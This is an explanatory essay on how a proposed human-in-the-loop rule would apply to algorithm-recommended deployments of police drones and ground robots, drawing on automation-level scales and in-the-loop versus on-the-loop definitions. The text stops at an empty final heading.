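# Human oversight of police robot deployment: what a human-in-the-loop rule requires when an algorithm recommends where to send the robot

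## Police robots and the rule that a human must decide where they go

A police robot is a machine, used by a police agency, that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the result. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) adopts this "sense-think-act" definition because it is broad enough for both drones and ground machines. The definition covers the tracked robots that bomb squads drive up to suspect packages, four-legged machines such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, and small camera drones. Very few police robots carry weapons. Drones and patrol robots mostly film, so deciding where to send one largely means deciding whom the police will watch.

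Software now helps decide where some police robots go. *Police Robots*, a policy framework from the Policing Project at New York University School of Law, proposes that humans keep "a reasonable degree of control" over where a police robot goes, with a human in the loop whenever an algorithm helps to choose. What an agency would have to do to follow this rule depends on how the robot moves and what the software contributes.

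### Steering the robot and choosing its destination

Robots differ in how much they do without a person. Under teleoperation, someone steers the robot from a distance, perhaps with a little help such as automatic braking before a collision. Under supervisory control, the operator (the person who commands or monitors the robot) names a destination, then watches and can override the robot as it finds its own way there. Some robots need even less supervision and can carry out a general goal, such as patrolling a car park, with nobody watching after the operator sets it. Isaacs and colleagues point out that these are modes of working, not types of machine. An officer can steer a robot by hand in one task and leave the same robot to patrol alone in the next.

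How the robot travels is a separate matter from who chose its destination, and the word "autonomous" tends to hide the difference. *Drone as First Responder* (January 2026), a CJTTEC technology brief funded by the US National Institute of Justice, describes the "autonomous deployment" that the drone maker BRINC offers, in which staff type in an address or drop a pin on a map and the drone flies there. The flight is automatic, but a human has made the whole deployment decision: whether, where, when and for how long to send the robot. Conversely, a pilot could fly a drone by hand the whole way to an address that software chose.

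Two settings matter most here, and the first is the emergency call. In a drone as first responder (DFR) programme, drones wait in docks or on rooftops around a city, and the agency sends one to a call, often before officers arrive. Chula Vista, California, began the practice in 2018. The main appeal is speed: Chula Vista's drones reach life-threatening calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for ground units, according to its own records, and police in Brookhaven, Georgia, report an average of 70 seconds. Any human approval has to happen within response times this short.

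The other setting is patrol, where a ground robot covers an area for hours or months without being called. In the best-known American case, New York stationed a 400-pound Knightscope K5 in the Times Square subway station for half of 2023. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* reports that observers rarely saw it leave its charging pad or move without a human beside it. The city did not bring it back after the pilot. Drones can also patrol along pre-set routes, but some agencies rule this out. The LAPD's *Drone as First Responder* page states that the unit answers calls and officers' requests and "does not patrol with the drones". People choosing a patrol area have time to deliberate, unlike those responding to a 911 call, but a poor choice can remain in effect for months.

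### What the software contributes

For the purposes of the rule, a recommendation is software output that proposes a deployment, such as an address for a drone or an area for a patrol robot. Recommendations for drones are based mostly on emergency-call data. The staff who run the drones receive calls from the dispatch system or directly from live 911 audio, and software can filter them so that staff see only calls within flying range. CJTTEC reports that in most DFR programmes, people then decide whether to send a drone. In Brookhaven, a communications operator listens to the call, runs through a mental checklist (the type of call, officers' safety and whether the drone could see anything useful) and asks a rooftop pilot to launch.

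Sensor alerts go further because they supply both a location and an implied reason to go there. The surveillance company Flock Safety linked its licence-plate cameras to drones from a start-up named Aerodome, with Scottsdale, Arizona, as the first customer. A camera could flag a stolen car and a drone could reach the spot within 90 seconds, but an officer or dispatcher still had to push the button, according to Axios' *A police drone might respond to your next 911 call* (2024). New York's police announced a similar use of gunshot detectors, also with an officer piloting the drone, according to RNA News' *New York City police will send drones to locations of reported robberies*, which notes concerns about the accuracy of the alerts.

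Police drones already launch without a pilot on a small scale. Miami Beach police are testing a feature for traffic stops in which an officer requests backup, the officer's body camera broadcasts its position, and a drone takes off and flies there by itself. Most of the department's flights are still manual. Redmond, Washington, runs its drones mainly in autonomous mode, though CJTTEC does not say whether software also chooses which calls they respond to.

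Vendors promise more than this. The same brief describes Aerodome's software, which Flock now owns, as able to judge whether a 911 call warrants a drone and to launch the nearest one, but it expressly does not validate vendors' claims. CJTTEC names no agency that has let software make this decision, and it calls dispatch without human involvement the "next evolution" of these programmes. In remarks that the University of Virginia published, Charles Werner of DRONERESPONDERS, a public-safety drone organisation, also describes automatic launch at the first 911 call as a future development.

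So far, place-based crime data has had its clearest effect on where drone docks are placed, which is decided before any flight. Brookhaven drew heat maps of calls from residents and of activity that officers started themselves, found that the two overlapped, and chose its two launch sites accordingly. The sites cover roughly half the city. The people who approve flights to particular calls will not revisit that choice, though it determines which residents can have a drone overhead in 70 seconds. Isaacs and colleagues describe a hypothetical traffic robot that would move from street to street based on where it predicts violations. They warn that if it learned from past enforcement, it might find the places where officers had looked rather than those where people drove badly.

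### How many agencies fly

In the United States, the legal hurdle for DFR is a federal rule that pilots must normally keep a drone in sight. Flying one across a city from a desk requires a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sped up the process in April 2025. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained and published in July 2026 show that from April 2025 to February 2026 the FAA granted such waivers to over 1,000 public safety agencies, compared with 976 in the previous seven years. Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* reports that approvals were most frequent at the start, with 410 in the first two months.

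The FAA's public list includes fire departments and even a city utilities department in Florida, so it does not show 1,000 police drone programmes. An agency with a waiver may also not have launched a programme. CJTTEC estimates that 1,700 agencies use drones in some way and only "several dozen" run DFR, but its source for the second figure dates from June 2024, before the rush. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that Axon, which sells DFR systems, told shareholders in 2026 that a mission launches somewhere in the country about every 30 seconds. That would be about a million flights a year, or around 600 times the 1,700 or so calls that Brookhaven's programme handled in 2024. Big cities fly more than Brookhaven, so it would take fewer than 600 programmes to reach that total, and Axon has an incentive to overstate it. The true number of programmes is probably well above several dozen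 by now, but nobody seems to have counted them.

Drone response programmes are clearly spreading. In the first days of December 2026 alone, *Phoenix police and fire departments launch drone-first-responder program to arrive at scenes* (O'Kelley, 2026) and *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls* (Cree, 2026) reported new programmes in Arizona's two largest cities. Tucson's is a one-year pilot for emergencies such as fires, serious crashes and swift-water rescues.

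EFF describes the wave of waivers as a shift from human-operated surveillance to "AI-based autonomous drone use". That fairly describes where the flying is heading, but agencies have not documented the same shift in how destinations are chosen. Even for flying, the standard waiver assumes one pilot per drone, and by March 2026 only 14 agencies had permission for one pilot to fly several, according to DroneXL.

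None of this federal paperwork addresses where police may send a drone. The FAA's guidance for applicants, *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025), calls DFR "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations" and covers altitude, lighting and collisions. Agencies must report incidents, but they do not have to give the FAA regular reports of their flights.

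### The Policing Project's provision

The proposed rule is the fifth item in the Policing Project's *Accountability*, one part of the framework. Under its main text, human operators should decide where a police robot navigates or patrols and how it interacts with its environment and with people, and audit logs should record their commands automatically.

A comment on this rule loosens it, saying that regulation should require operators to exercise "a reasonable degree of control" over decisions about where a robot goes. A human operator should take part in the decision to send a robot to a particular area. If an algorithm assists, there should be a human-in-the-loop, meaning that the robot does not go unless a human acts. (Under the weaker human-on-the-loop arrangement, the robot goes unless a human stops it.) The robot may make some navigation decisions alone, such as how to avoid obstacles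 and hazards. The stated goal is "meaningful human oversight and accountability over decision-making".

On its face, the rule is satisfied when a dispatcher reads a licence-plate alert and launches a drone, but not when software launches one based on its own reading of a 911 call. Cases between these are less clear. The rule does not define "algorithmic assistance", which could mean only explicit suggestions or could also include the filter that decides which calls staff see. It mentions robots that work out the best route to a location, but leaves open whether choosing a route is just navigation, like avoiding a lamp post, or a decision about which streets to film. In the Miami Beach trial, a human does act, since the officer at the roadside asks for help, but someone else controls the drone. The logging duty covers commands, and a recommendation the operator rejects produces no command,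 so an agency could comply with the letter of the rule and keep no record of that recommendation.

The largest gap, which the drafters acknowledge, is that "reasonable degree of control" has no precise definition. In a footnote, they write that courts have probably not yet had a chance to define the level of control precisely, and they suggest that courts and policymakers look to research on human-computer and human-robot interaction. This suggestion is sensible but limited. Researchers in that field can measure how long a robot runs acceptably without attention, or how often people catch a machine's mistakes. But experiments cannot settle how many missed mistakes are too many, so whoever writes the rule will have to choose a number or a standard and defend it.

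The framework is a self-described "template for regulation" that binds no one until a legislature or an agency adopts it.

The rule's drafters partly explain their reasons in the neighbouring provision, on disclosing patrol locations in advance. They worry that police will send robots to some neighbourhoods and human officers to others, and that a robot posted at a protest or a place of worship will deter people from going. As an example of the first concern, Isaacs and colleagues cite two early deployments of the New York police's robot dog, to a Bronx neighbourhood and a Manhattan housing project, both of which drew heavy public scrutiny.

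But the paper presents those outings as the result of police discretion, not of an algorithm's advice. Having a human decide does not guarantee equal deployment, and CJTTEC warns that bias can enter when drone staff choose among calls without clear guidelines. It does ensure that someone can give reasons for the decision and answer for them, which is the accountability that the provision names as its goal. To make the overall pattern of deployment fair, Isaacs and colleagues want elected lawmakers to settle the trade-off between sending robots where police see most need and sparing communities that already have too much policing. A rule about who decides would work alongside the limits lawmakers set but could not replace them.

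Some critics would rather have no usage rules because they think a policy makes the technology look legitimate. Max Isaacs responds in Governing that without them, police will use robots with few restrictions.

### The law since 2023

When Isaacs and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, twenty states had laws on police drones. Nearly all required a warrant in some form before police used a drone to collect evidence. Seven dealt with weapons and two with facial recognition. The survey found almost nothing on ground robots.

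Not much has changed. Governing describes three later bills, of which one failed in Massachusetts, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another in California, and a third was pending in New York when the article appeared. All three dealt with robots that are armed or could injure people, and none addressed who chooses where a robot goes. In 2026, CJTTEC counted at least 18 states with warrant requirements. Its list matches the 2023 list without Idaho and Kentucky, but it relies on a 2019 overview, so it is poor evidence that states have added or dropped requirements. In July 2026, EFF still found no substantial regulation of the use of force by drone.

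The warrant laws restrict some deployments, but most have exceptions for emergencies, which make up much of the work of DFR programmes. Illinois, Minnesota, Utah and Vermont also make agencies report their drone deployments to designated authorities. California's AB 481 comes closest to providing a place for a rule on human control. It requires police to give notice and have a use policy in place before they acquire drones, and to report on their use every year. A city council could already ask for a human-decision clause in that policy. Neither Governing nor CJTTEC names a state that requires such a clause.

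## Sorting deployment decisions by how much human control each needs

A council that wanted a human to decide where police robots go would have to say which decisions it meant. "Where the robot goes" covers at least eight:

1. Authorized purposes: what police may use a robot for at all, such as emergency calls, searches for missing people or general surveillance.
2. Eligible areas: where robots may work, including the siting of drone docks and any places that are off limits.
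3. Dispatch: sending this robot to this address or area now.
4. Route: the streets and back yards the robot crosses on the way.
5. Obstacle avoidance: small departures from the route to miss a tree, a wire or a pedestrian.
6. Diversion: leaving the assigned task for something new.
7. Following: keeping the camera on a person or vehicle as it moves.
8. Ending: when the robot stops watching and goes back.

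People can set the purposes and eligible areas as policy, months ahead. The Policing Project wants the regulatory process to set the purposes, instead of leaving them to agencies or individual officers. It also wants to bar police from collecting data for an authorized purpose and then using it for an unauthorized one. The other six decisions come up while the robot is working, sometimes more than once in a flight. For example, staff may reroute a drone in mid-air when a more urgent call comes in. CJTTEC notes that the return to base can be manual or automatic.

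Software already plays a part in most of these six decisions. Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026) reports on a talk by Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, who demonstrated one product that plans routes and another, Shadow, that follows a person or vehicle once someone has selected it. Bry said Shadow tracks about as well as a novice or intermediate pilot. Skydio is training it to predict where a vehicle will go so that it does not lose sight of one that turns behind a building. Incidents can also appear on the drone staff's screens during the emergency call, which Bry said saves one or two minutes.

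In the resulting workflow, as Police1 describes it, a call arrives, a suitable robot is selected and launched, information comes back, and then "a human makes the operational decision". That human decides how to respond to the video, but the description doesn't specify who decided to send the robot to record it.

Consent to one of the eight decisions is not consent to the others. The approver is the person who must consent to a recommended deployment. An approver who sends a drone to an address has not also agreed that it should follow a man who walks away from there.

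### How much of a decision the software has already made

Two cases help to show what software can take over within a single decision.

In case A, acoustic sensors detect a bang, software places it at an address, and the drone system proposes a flight there. Omaha's police use a similar process. According to *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder*, by SoundThinking, which sells the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, a computer locates the sound and a human reviewer confirms that it was gunfire, all within roughly 60 seconds. The alert appears on the police drone dashboard, a pilot can launch in about 20 seconds, and the drone flies itself to the spot.

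In case B, forecasting software uses past crime reports and calls to score every part of a city each afternoon, then proposes the highest-scoring area for a ground robot to patrol that night. Case B is hypothetical, but some ground robots already patrol without supervision, and police departments have bought place-based crime forecasts for more than a decade.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to break such systems into parts. It separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A designer can automate each one to a different extent. In Omaha, sensors gather the information, software and a reviewer analyse it, a pilot chooses what to do, and the drone carries out most of the action.

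They also use a ten-level scale of machine authority, which builds on earlier work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
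7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if the computer decides to.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the human.

A drone system that proposes a flight and waits for a pilot is at level 5, while one that launches on the alert and notifies the pilot is at level 7. Vendors offer both. Police in Pueblo, Colorado, evaluate gunshot alerts and launch drones by hand, but SoundThinking's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration* describes a link that will allow automatic launches once it is fully working. Skydio advertises automatic responses to the same alerts. *Autonomous Drone & Gunshot Detection System Enhances Public Safety Response* (Widdows, 2025) contains the fastest response claimed, from two companies that promise a drone above the shooter in under 20 seconds. These sources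 describe what the products can do, so they are weak evidence of how police use them.

Some steps on the scale are larger than others. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that the human's role changes in kind between level 5, which is human-in-the-loop, and level 6, which is human-on-the-loop.

The scale has another limit, which matters more for drafting a rule. It mainly describes choosing and acting, so a system can score low even when its analysis has largely determined the decision. Suppose a police commander in case B sees the five highest-scoring areas and picks one. This is level 3, and the commander makes a real choice, but the forecast has already excluded the rest of the city. It has also defined what counts as need, perhaps by counting reported car break-ins and leaving out unreported assaults. This arrangement would still satisfy the Policing Project's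 provision as worded.

Something similar can happen in case A. SoundThinking reports that only 17% of more than 3,300 gunshot alerts in Pueblo over two years came with a 911 call. For the other 2,700 or so, staff had no caller's account to check the alert against when they decided whether to fly. The missing calls could mean that people do not report gunfire, as the company concludes, or that some alerts were false alarms. The figure alone is not enough to tell which.

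Even a filter on incoming calls can make part of the dispatch decision. If it hides calls that it scores as not worth a flight, staff never see calls they might have chosen. Hiding calls beyond the drone's range doesn't take a choice away from staff, because the drone couldn't reach them anyway.

Parasuraman and colleagues would allow heavy automation of gathering and analysing information where it proves reliable, but would reserve high levels of automated choosing and acting for low-risk situations. This advice suits case A, because whether a gun was fired is a question of fact, and officers can sometimes confirm gunfire by finding a victim or shell casings. It works less well for case B, where reliability is hard to establish. Whether an area needs a patrol robot depends on which offences the police most want to prevent and whom they are willing to film, and a forecast built on police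 records may partly reflect where officers patrolled before. Human control in case B therefore has to begin before the list of areas appears, with people choosing the data, the offences to predict and the number of options on the screen.

*Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) presents a version of the scale for robots. Its ten levels, from manual control to full autonomy, depend on how much of a task's sensing, planning and acting the human and the robot each do. Isaacs and colleagues took their terms for police robots, such as teleoperation and executive control, from this paper.

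Beer, Fisk and Rogers define autonomy as the ability to pursue a goal without outside control, whether a person or the robot set the goal. A high level on their scale therefore does not show who chose the patrol area. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* (2024) criticises such scales for reducing autonomy to a single dimension, the amount of human involvement. Anyone applying a deployment rule needs to know which decision the human was involved in.

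### Four questions for sorting the decisions

The scales describe how much authority a machine has but don't determine how much it should have. That depends mostly on whether the decision affects people's rights or safety, whether anyone can undo it, whether there is time to involve a human, and whether it involves discretion over whom to watch.

An agency should consider rights and safety when sorting decisions because human attention is scarce and should go where a mistake would hurt someone. Passing a chimney on the left or the right affects nobody, but filming the door of a clinic might, since, as Isaacs and colleagues warn, a record of someone's movements can reveal medical treatment, religious worship or membership of a support group. Not sending the robot can also do harm. Chula Vista's drone operators cleared nearly a quarter of their cases without sending officers, which spared some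 residents an encounter with armed police. In one case the drone showed that a reported gun was a lighter. An effect on rights or safety is therefore a reason to examine a decision more closely, not a reason to refuse deployment. Agencies also need other criteria, because almost anything a robot with a camera does affects somebody's privacy.

The power to stop a robot is worth more when the decision to send it can be undone. If stopping the robot puts things right, an agency can send it first and correct mistakes afterwards. Agencies should judge whether a decision can be undone by its effects on people, not by whether the robot can be recalled. An operator can turn a drone round in seconds, but by then it has already filmed the people below. Deleting the footage helps them, but it will not bring back anyone who left a rally because a police drone appeared. Delay can also do irreversible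 harm if someone is bleeding at the address.

If a machine must act before a human can respond, that is a reason to make the human decision earlier rather than drop it. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks a person to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the person overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. No human can approve the braking as it happens, but people can set the brakes' sensitivity in advance, perhaps within limits fixed by law.

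Agencies should also measure how much time the human decision adds. By SoundThinking's figures, Omaha takes about 80 seconds from the shot to the launch, and the pilot accounts for 20 of them. Launching automatically would save at most those 20 seconds, which could matter to someone with a gunshot wound, but most of the delay comes before the pilot sees anything.

The amount of human control a deployment decision needs should depend most on how much discretion it involves over whom to watch. Testers can check whether a robot avoids pedestrians, but no test can show that police ought to film one block and not the next, so a person has to make that choice and answer for it.

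A serious objection to this is that human discretion produced uneven policing in the first place. Isaacs and colleagues cite evidence that officers stop, search and arrest Black Americans more often, and they accept that machines with less discretion could in theory reduce the disparity. An approver can say yes to a gunshot alert in one neighbourhood and no to the same alert in another. A standing authorization, meaning a rule set in advance that lets the system deploy the robot in defined cases without approval each time, would treat both alerts alike.

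That is a good argument for standing authorizations in some cases, but they shift discretion to the people who write the rule and those who decide where the sensors go, since a gunshot detector can only send drones to places where the agency has installed it. At least a council can see and debate those choices beforehand. Agencies should avoid letting software rank cases against each other by criteria that nobody with authority has approved.

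Software can make and log decisions that have no real effect on rights or safety. If a decision involves choosing whom to watch and there is time for review, a human should approve it first. If the effects are serious and there is no time, people should decide in advance, through tested settings or a standing authorization that leaves no judgment to the software, and someone should be able to stop the robot. The ability to stop the robot is enough by itself only if the effects are reversible and the software is not choosing whom to watch.

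### Borderline decisions

Suppose that in case A the approver has sent the drone, and its routing software steers it around restricted airspace and over a protest march. The Policing Project would let a robot avoid obstacles and hazards by itself. Even if, on a narrow reading, the software did only that, the detour affects the marchers' rights because it brings them within view of a police camera, and nobody can fully undo it. An override is enough for the self-driving car because a wrong turn there mainly inconveniences the passengers.

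There may be no time to consult anyone mid-flight, so people need to exercise most of the control before takeoff. Police usually know about a march beforehand and can mark it as an area to avoid. They can also keep the camera from recording until the drone reaches its destination. This prevents it from filming marchers along the way, but it could still scare them off because they cannot tell whether it is recording. The operator also needs a way to change the route if there is an unexpected gathering. If the software proposed stopping to observe the march, that would be a new deployment and would need its own approval.

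Diverting a drone to another call needs the same approval as a dispatch. Although it can feel like part of the same flight, it sends a camera to different people and takes it away from the first caller. Drone staff already make such choices by hand, so there is evidently time for approval. On the ground, the robot's own sensors may prompt a diversion. Isaacs and colleagues mention robots in South Korea that are designed to detect aggressive behaviour. If a patrol robot left its area to investigate everything its software flagged, the software would determine whom it watched.

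Following a person involves two decisions, choosing whom to follow and keeping that person in the frame. Keeping them in the frame is close to obstacle avoidance, since it happens fast and a tester can measure how well the software does it. Choosing the person is purely a matter of discretion, and an operator is normally watching the video by then, so there is little excuse for leaving the choice to software. It is harder to decide how long one choice should last. Following someone for a minute from the scene of a shooting is very different from following them for an hour to their home, and it would be sensible to require fresh approval after a set time or distance.

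Ending a deployment seems harmless to automate, and a drone should need no approval to return automatically when its battery is low. But a rule ought to require a human decision to extend a deployment where drones work in relays. Battery life used to limit how long a drone could watch a place, but in Omaha a fresh drone can take over as the first runs low, so the surveillance continues until someone decides to stop it.

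### The two cases side by side

The table shows how the four functions and the four questions apply to the dispatch decision in each case, then lists the later decisions that the approver's consent does not cover.

| | Case A: gunshot alert | Case B: patrol forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Fly a drone to this address now | Patrol this area with a ground robot tonight |
| Gathering information | Acoustic sensors | Past crime reports and calls |
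| Analysing it | Software locates the sound; a reviewer confirms gunfire | Software scores and ranks areas |
| Choosing | Approver launches or declines | Approver accepts, changes or rejects the area |
| Acting | Drone flies itself | Robot patrols by itself |
| Rights or safety affected? | Yes: a possible victim, officers and residents | Yes: everyone who passes during the patrol |
| Can anyone undo it? | The drone can turn back; footage and lost time remain | The robot can move; hours of footage and any deterrent effect remain |
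| Time for a human? | Seconds | Hours |
| Discretion over whom to watch? | Limited, since the alert fixes the place | Extensive |
| Control over dispatch | Approval first; a narrow standing authorization is defensible if measured delays justify it | Approval first, with written reasons |
| Diversion or following | New human decision | New human decision |
| Ending | Automatic return allowed; a relay needs a human decision | End time fixed at approval; an extension needs a human decision |

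Case B gets the stricter treatment although it is neither urgent nor dramatic. Waiting an hour for a commander to think does almost no harm, particularly as the benefit of patrol robots is in doubt. Knightscope claims that its robots cut crime reports by 46% in Huntington Park, California, but Isaacs and colleagues found only sparse evidence that the robots were responsible. The Policing Project's disclosure provision would also make agencies publish their reasons for choosing each patrol location, unless they document significant grounds for secrecy. The software's ranking would hardly be a sufficient reason. To give a better one, a commander will need to know what the score measures and whether there is a mosque or a planned demonstration in the area.

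In Case A, checking compliance by looking for a human somewhere in the process could be misleading. If Omaha launched drones automatically on every confirmed alert, each flight would still require the reviewer's confirmation, so the agency could say that a human was involved in every flight. Baum and Laux observe that whether a human counts as in the loop depends on how one defines the decision. The reviewer decides whether a noise was gunfire, but not the separate question of whether the police should put a camera over that street.

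## Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop: approving a deployment or stopping it

Once an agency has settled which decision a human should control, it has to choose whether the robot waits for that person's approval or goes unless they stop it.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux think that a person's causal role in a decision is what matters, and that talk of being in or on a loop hides it. They define a human as in the loop if the decision process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them.

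Both definitions depend on what would have happened without the human. Suppose a sergeant watches an automatic launch on a screen, sees nothing wrong and lets it go ahead. The sergeant would have vetoed a bad launch, but is on the loop because this one would have happened without anyone watching. If the sergeant does step in, that flight's outcome depends on a human, so the two arrangements can look alike from inside the control room. The difference becomes clear over many flights, because an approver has to act on every one, while a monitor acts only on the few that need changing.

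Corrections can come during, after or before a deployment, and Chula Vista's drone programme has an example of each. During a flight, the officer at the controls watches the video and can turn the drone back, which Baum and Laux call synchronous involvement. After flights, people can review what happened and change how the programme runs (asynchronous involvement). Government Technology's *Drone Cops* reports that Chula Vista's police cut back the calls they fly to after hearing privacy concerns. Before flights, people can set limits (anticipatory involvement), such as the department's policy that the camera points at the horizon by default while the drone flies home.

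Only someone acting during the event can change the decision. That period can be long, because it lasts until the decision takes effect. A commander who reads tonight's patrol list at five o'clock, and can strike out an area before the robot leaves at nine, is acting during the event.

Baum and Laux put conditions on anticipatory human involvement, since otherwise every design choice would count. The limits must apply to a system in service and suit the particular setting, and people must be able to revise them after seeing how the system behaves. A standing authorization therefore qualifies only if someone has the power to rewrite it, and a launch threshold that the vendor fixed and nobody can change is just part of the design.

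### Where the terms came from

The loop in "human-in-the-loop" was originally the feedback loop of a control system. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator makes a correction, which the sensor then measures. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase in a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who divided control systems into those with a human in this loop and those without.

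The terms then got their best-known definitions from the debate about autonomous weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), in-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do both by themselves "under the oversight of a human operator" who can override them. Even these early definitions use the word "oversight" only for the power to override.

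According to Human Rights Watch (2013), the US Defense Department's directive of the same year instead used "semi-autonomous weapon system" for the lowest level of autonomy it covered. The Policing Project built its rule around "the loop", a term that DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, says appears nowhere in the department's policy, although officials use it constantly.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe the modern phrase "human in the loop" as a merger of several traditions. In aviation the human prevents harm, in weapons the human authorizes serious actions, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback that trains the system. The police rule works as in the weapons tradition, in that nothing happens until a human acts, but its goal is to prevent harm, as in aviation.

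The terms are still not settled. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price define a human in the loop so broadly that the term includes people on the loop, as DiNapoli notes. Baum and Laux call the in-the-loop role "constitutive", but *Metis AI* (2026) calls it "supervisory" and reserves "constitutive" for people who do the task themselves with a machine's help. If a police rule uses these terms without defining them, an agency can pick whichever definition it already meets.

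### Testing the definitions on hard cases

If a drone launches after 30 seconds unless an officer cancels, the officer is on the loop, however closely they watch the countdown. Adding a "launch now" button that skips the rest of the countdown would not change this, because the drone would have launched anyway. An auditor who counted button presses in the log as approvals would wrongly conclude that the officer was in the loop. The officer would be in the loop if the proposal lapsed after 30 seconds unless they approved it, though the screen could look almost identical.

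A standing authorization for all top-priority calls already exists as a product. According to Motorola Solutions' *The ultimate DFR guide* (2026), police can set drones to launch automatically when a high-priority 911 call enters the dispatch system. The company also sells software that listens for words such as "gun" or "heart attack" and suggests a launch to the pilot. A pilot who receives the suggestion is in the loop. With automatic launch, the people who wrote the setting are on the loop in the anticipatory sense, as long as they can revise it.

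If a drone flies only after a dispatcher enters the call as high priority, the dispatcher's contribution is necessary, so a literal reading of the definition puts the dispatcher in the loop. It also puts the person who dialled 911 in the loop. Baum and Laux can avoid this result by starting the process when the coded call reaches the drone software, but an agency that wanted to look compliant could start it earlier. A rule can close this gap by requiring the human contribution to be a decision about the deployment itself. Coding a call as urgent or confirming a gunshot would not count.

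When a commander approves a list of twelve patrols with one click, the commander is in the loop for all twelve, because no robot leaves without the click. In practice, the commander's power over any one patrol is closer to a veto, since every patrol on the list goes ahead once the list is approved unless the commander notices it and removes it. An agency could report twelve human approvals when a person had considered only one list. The causal definition doesn't distinguish this from twelve separate decisions, because it depends only on whether the person's contribution was necessary, not on how many judgments went into it.

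Baum and Laux state that a mandatory sign-off puts the human in the loop "however routine" it becomes. An approver who clicks without looking meets the definition as fully as one who reads every alert.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, would rank even the careful approver lower than this. They model the human as something a program consults while it runs, and ask whether the human's answers can change the program's result. If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver can only halt the planner. They call this "trivial monitoring" and equate it with being on the loop. Choosing among several routes gives the driver more influence, and working with the planner from the start gives the most.

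This scheme treats a halt as no result. That makes sense for a route planner, but when a police drone stays in its dock, people go unfilmed, which is a result for them. Still, the scheme captures a difference that the causal definition misses. A commander who can only accept or reject the software's one proposed area has less control than one who can compare several areas or name another.

An operator who approves a flight and then monitors it is in the loop for the dispatch and on the loop for what the drone does afterwards. Both roles are needed because the operator approves only the address, and has to monitor the flight to catch a wrong turn or a camera that lingers on a neighbour's garden. Chula Vista works roughly this way. Government Technology reports that the officer who flies the drone also decides independently when to launch it.

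### Whether a required approval is oversight

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared, and put in a position, to monitor a system and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. They conclude that oversight is always on-the-loop, since overseers must be able to step in but do not take part in every decision. An approver does take part in every decision and is therefore one of the components that someone should oversee. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts this scheme, concludes more bluntly that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

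This complicates the Policing Project's demand for a human-in-the-loop, which is meant to secure "meaningful human oversight". If Baum and Laux are right, human approval and meaningful oversight are different things. Officers could comply with the rule by approving every recommended flight without reading the alert, which would provide no oversight. There might be a good deal of oversight at an agency that broke the rule by launching flights automatically but had alert staff who called back the bad ones.

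An obvious objection is that an approver who refuses a mistaken deployment seems to be exercising oversight, even though the drone was waiting for permission. For example, an approver might study a gunshot alert, remember that there is a fireworks display on that street, and refuse the flight. The approver has then monitored the system's output, found a mistake and prevented the harm.

Baum and Laux's reply is that one person can hold two roles. As the gate, the approver is part of the process. As the overseer, the same approver stands back from the process and checks it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system to do their job, but also overrides its errors and reports patterns of error to others. (Baum and Laux are among the co-authors, so this illustrates their view more than it independently supports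 it.)

On this account, the fireworks refusal can be oversight, but only if the approver contributes something that the approval step doesn't provide. Baum and Laux think combining the roles is risky. Having to act keeps the approver engaged and familiar with the system, but it can take away the distance they need to criticise it, and it exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Mitchell and colleagues see the same double role in people who use AI agents on their computers. These users must get their own work done while approving the agent's steps, and they often stop paying close attention to what they approve.

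Much of the objection holds even if the reply is right. If the approver can also be an overseer, then "oversight implies on the loop" is partly a point about how to use the word "oversight", and a drafter need not give up prior approval because of it. The claim is still useful as a practical warning that an approval requirement guarantees only a click. The Policing Project's rule would be sounder if it kept the required approval, did not treat that approval as evidence of oversight, and covered oversight in a separate provision.

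Baum and Laux suggest two ways to make up for the approver's lack of distance. One is to add people whose approval is not required for a deployment. If the officer who launches the drone is also the only one available to monitor it, someone else can review the pattern of launches, and a third person can check compliance with the law. The other is to design the software to show approvers when their judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

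Adding a second approver is not the same remedy. In Brookhaven, a communications operator requests a flight and a pilot launches it. Having two people in the loop may catch some errors, but both have to keep the flights moving. Public flight records can help residents find a bad pattern. Chula Vista Police Department (2026), for example, publishes a map and a short explanation of every mission. But residents cannot intervene, so someone with authority over the programme has to act on what they find.

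### Critics of the loop

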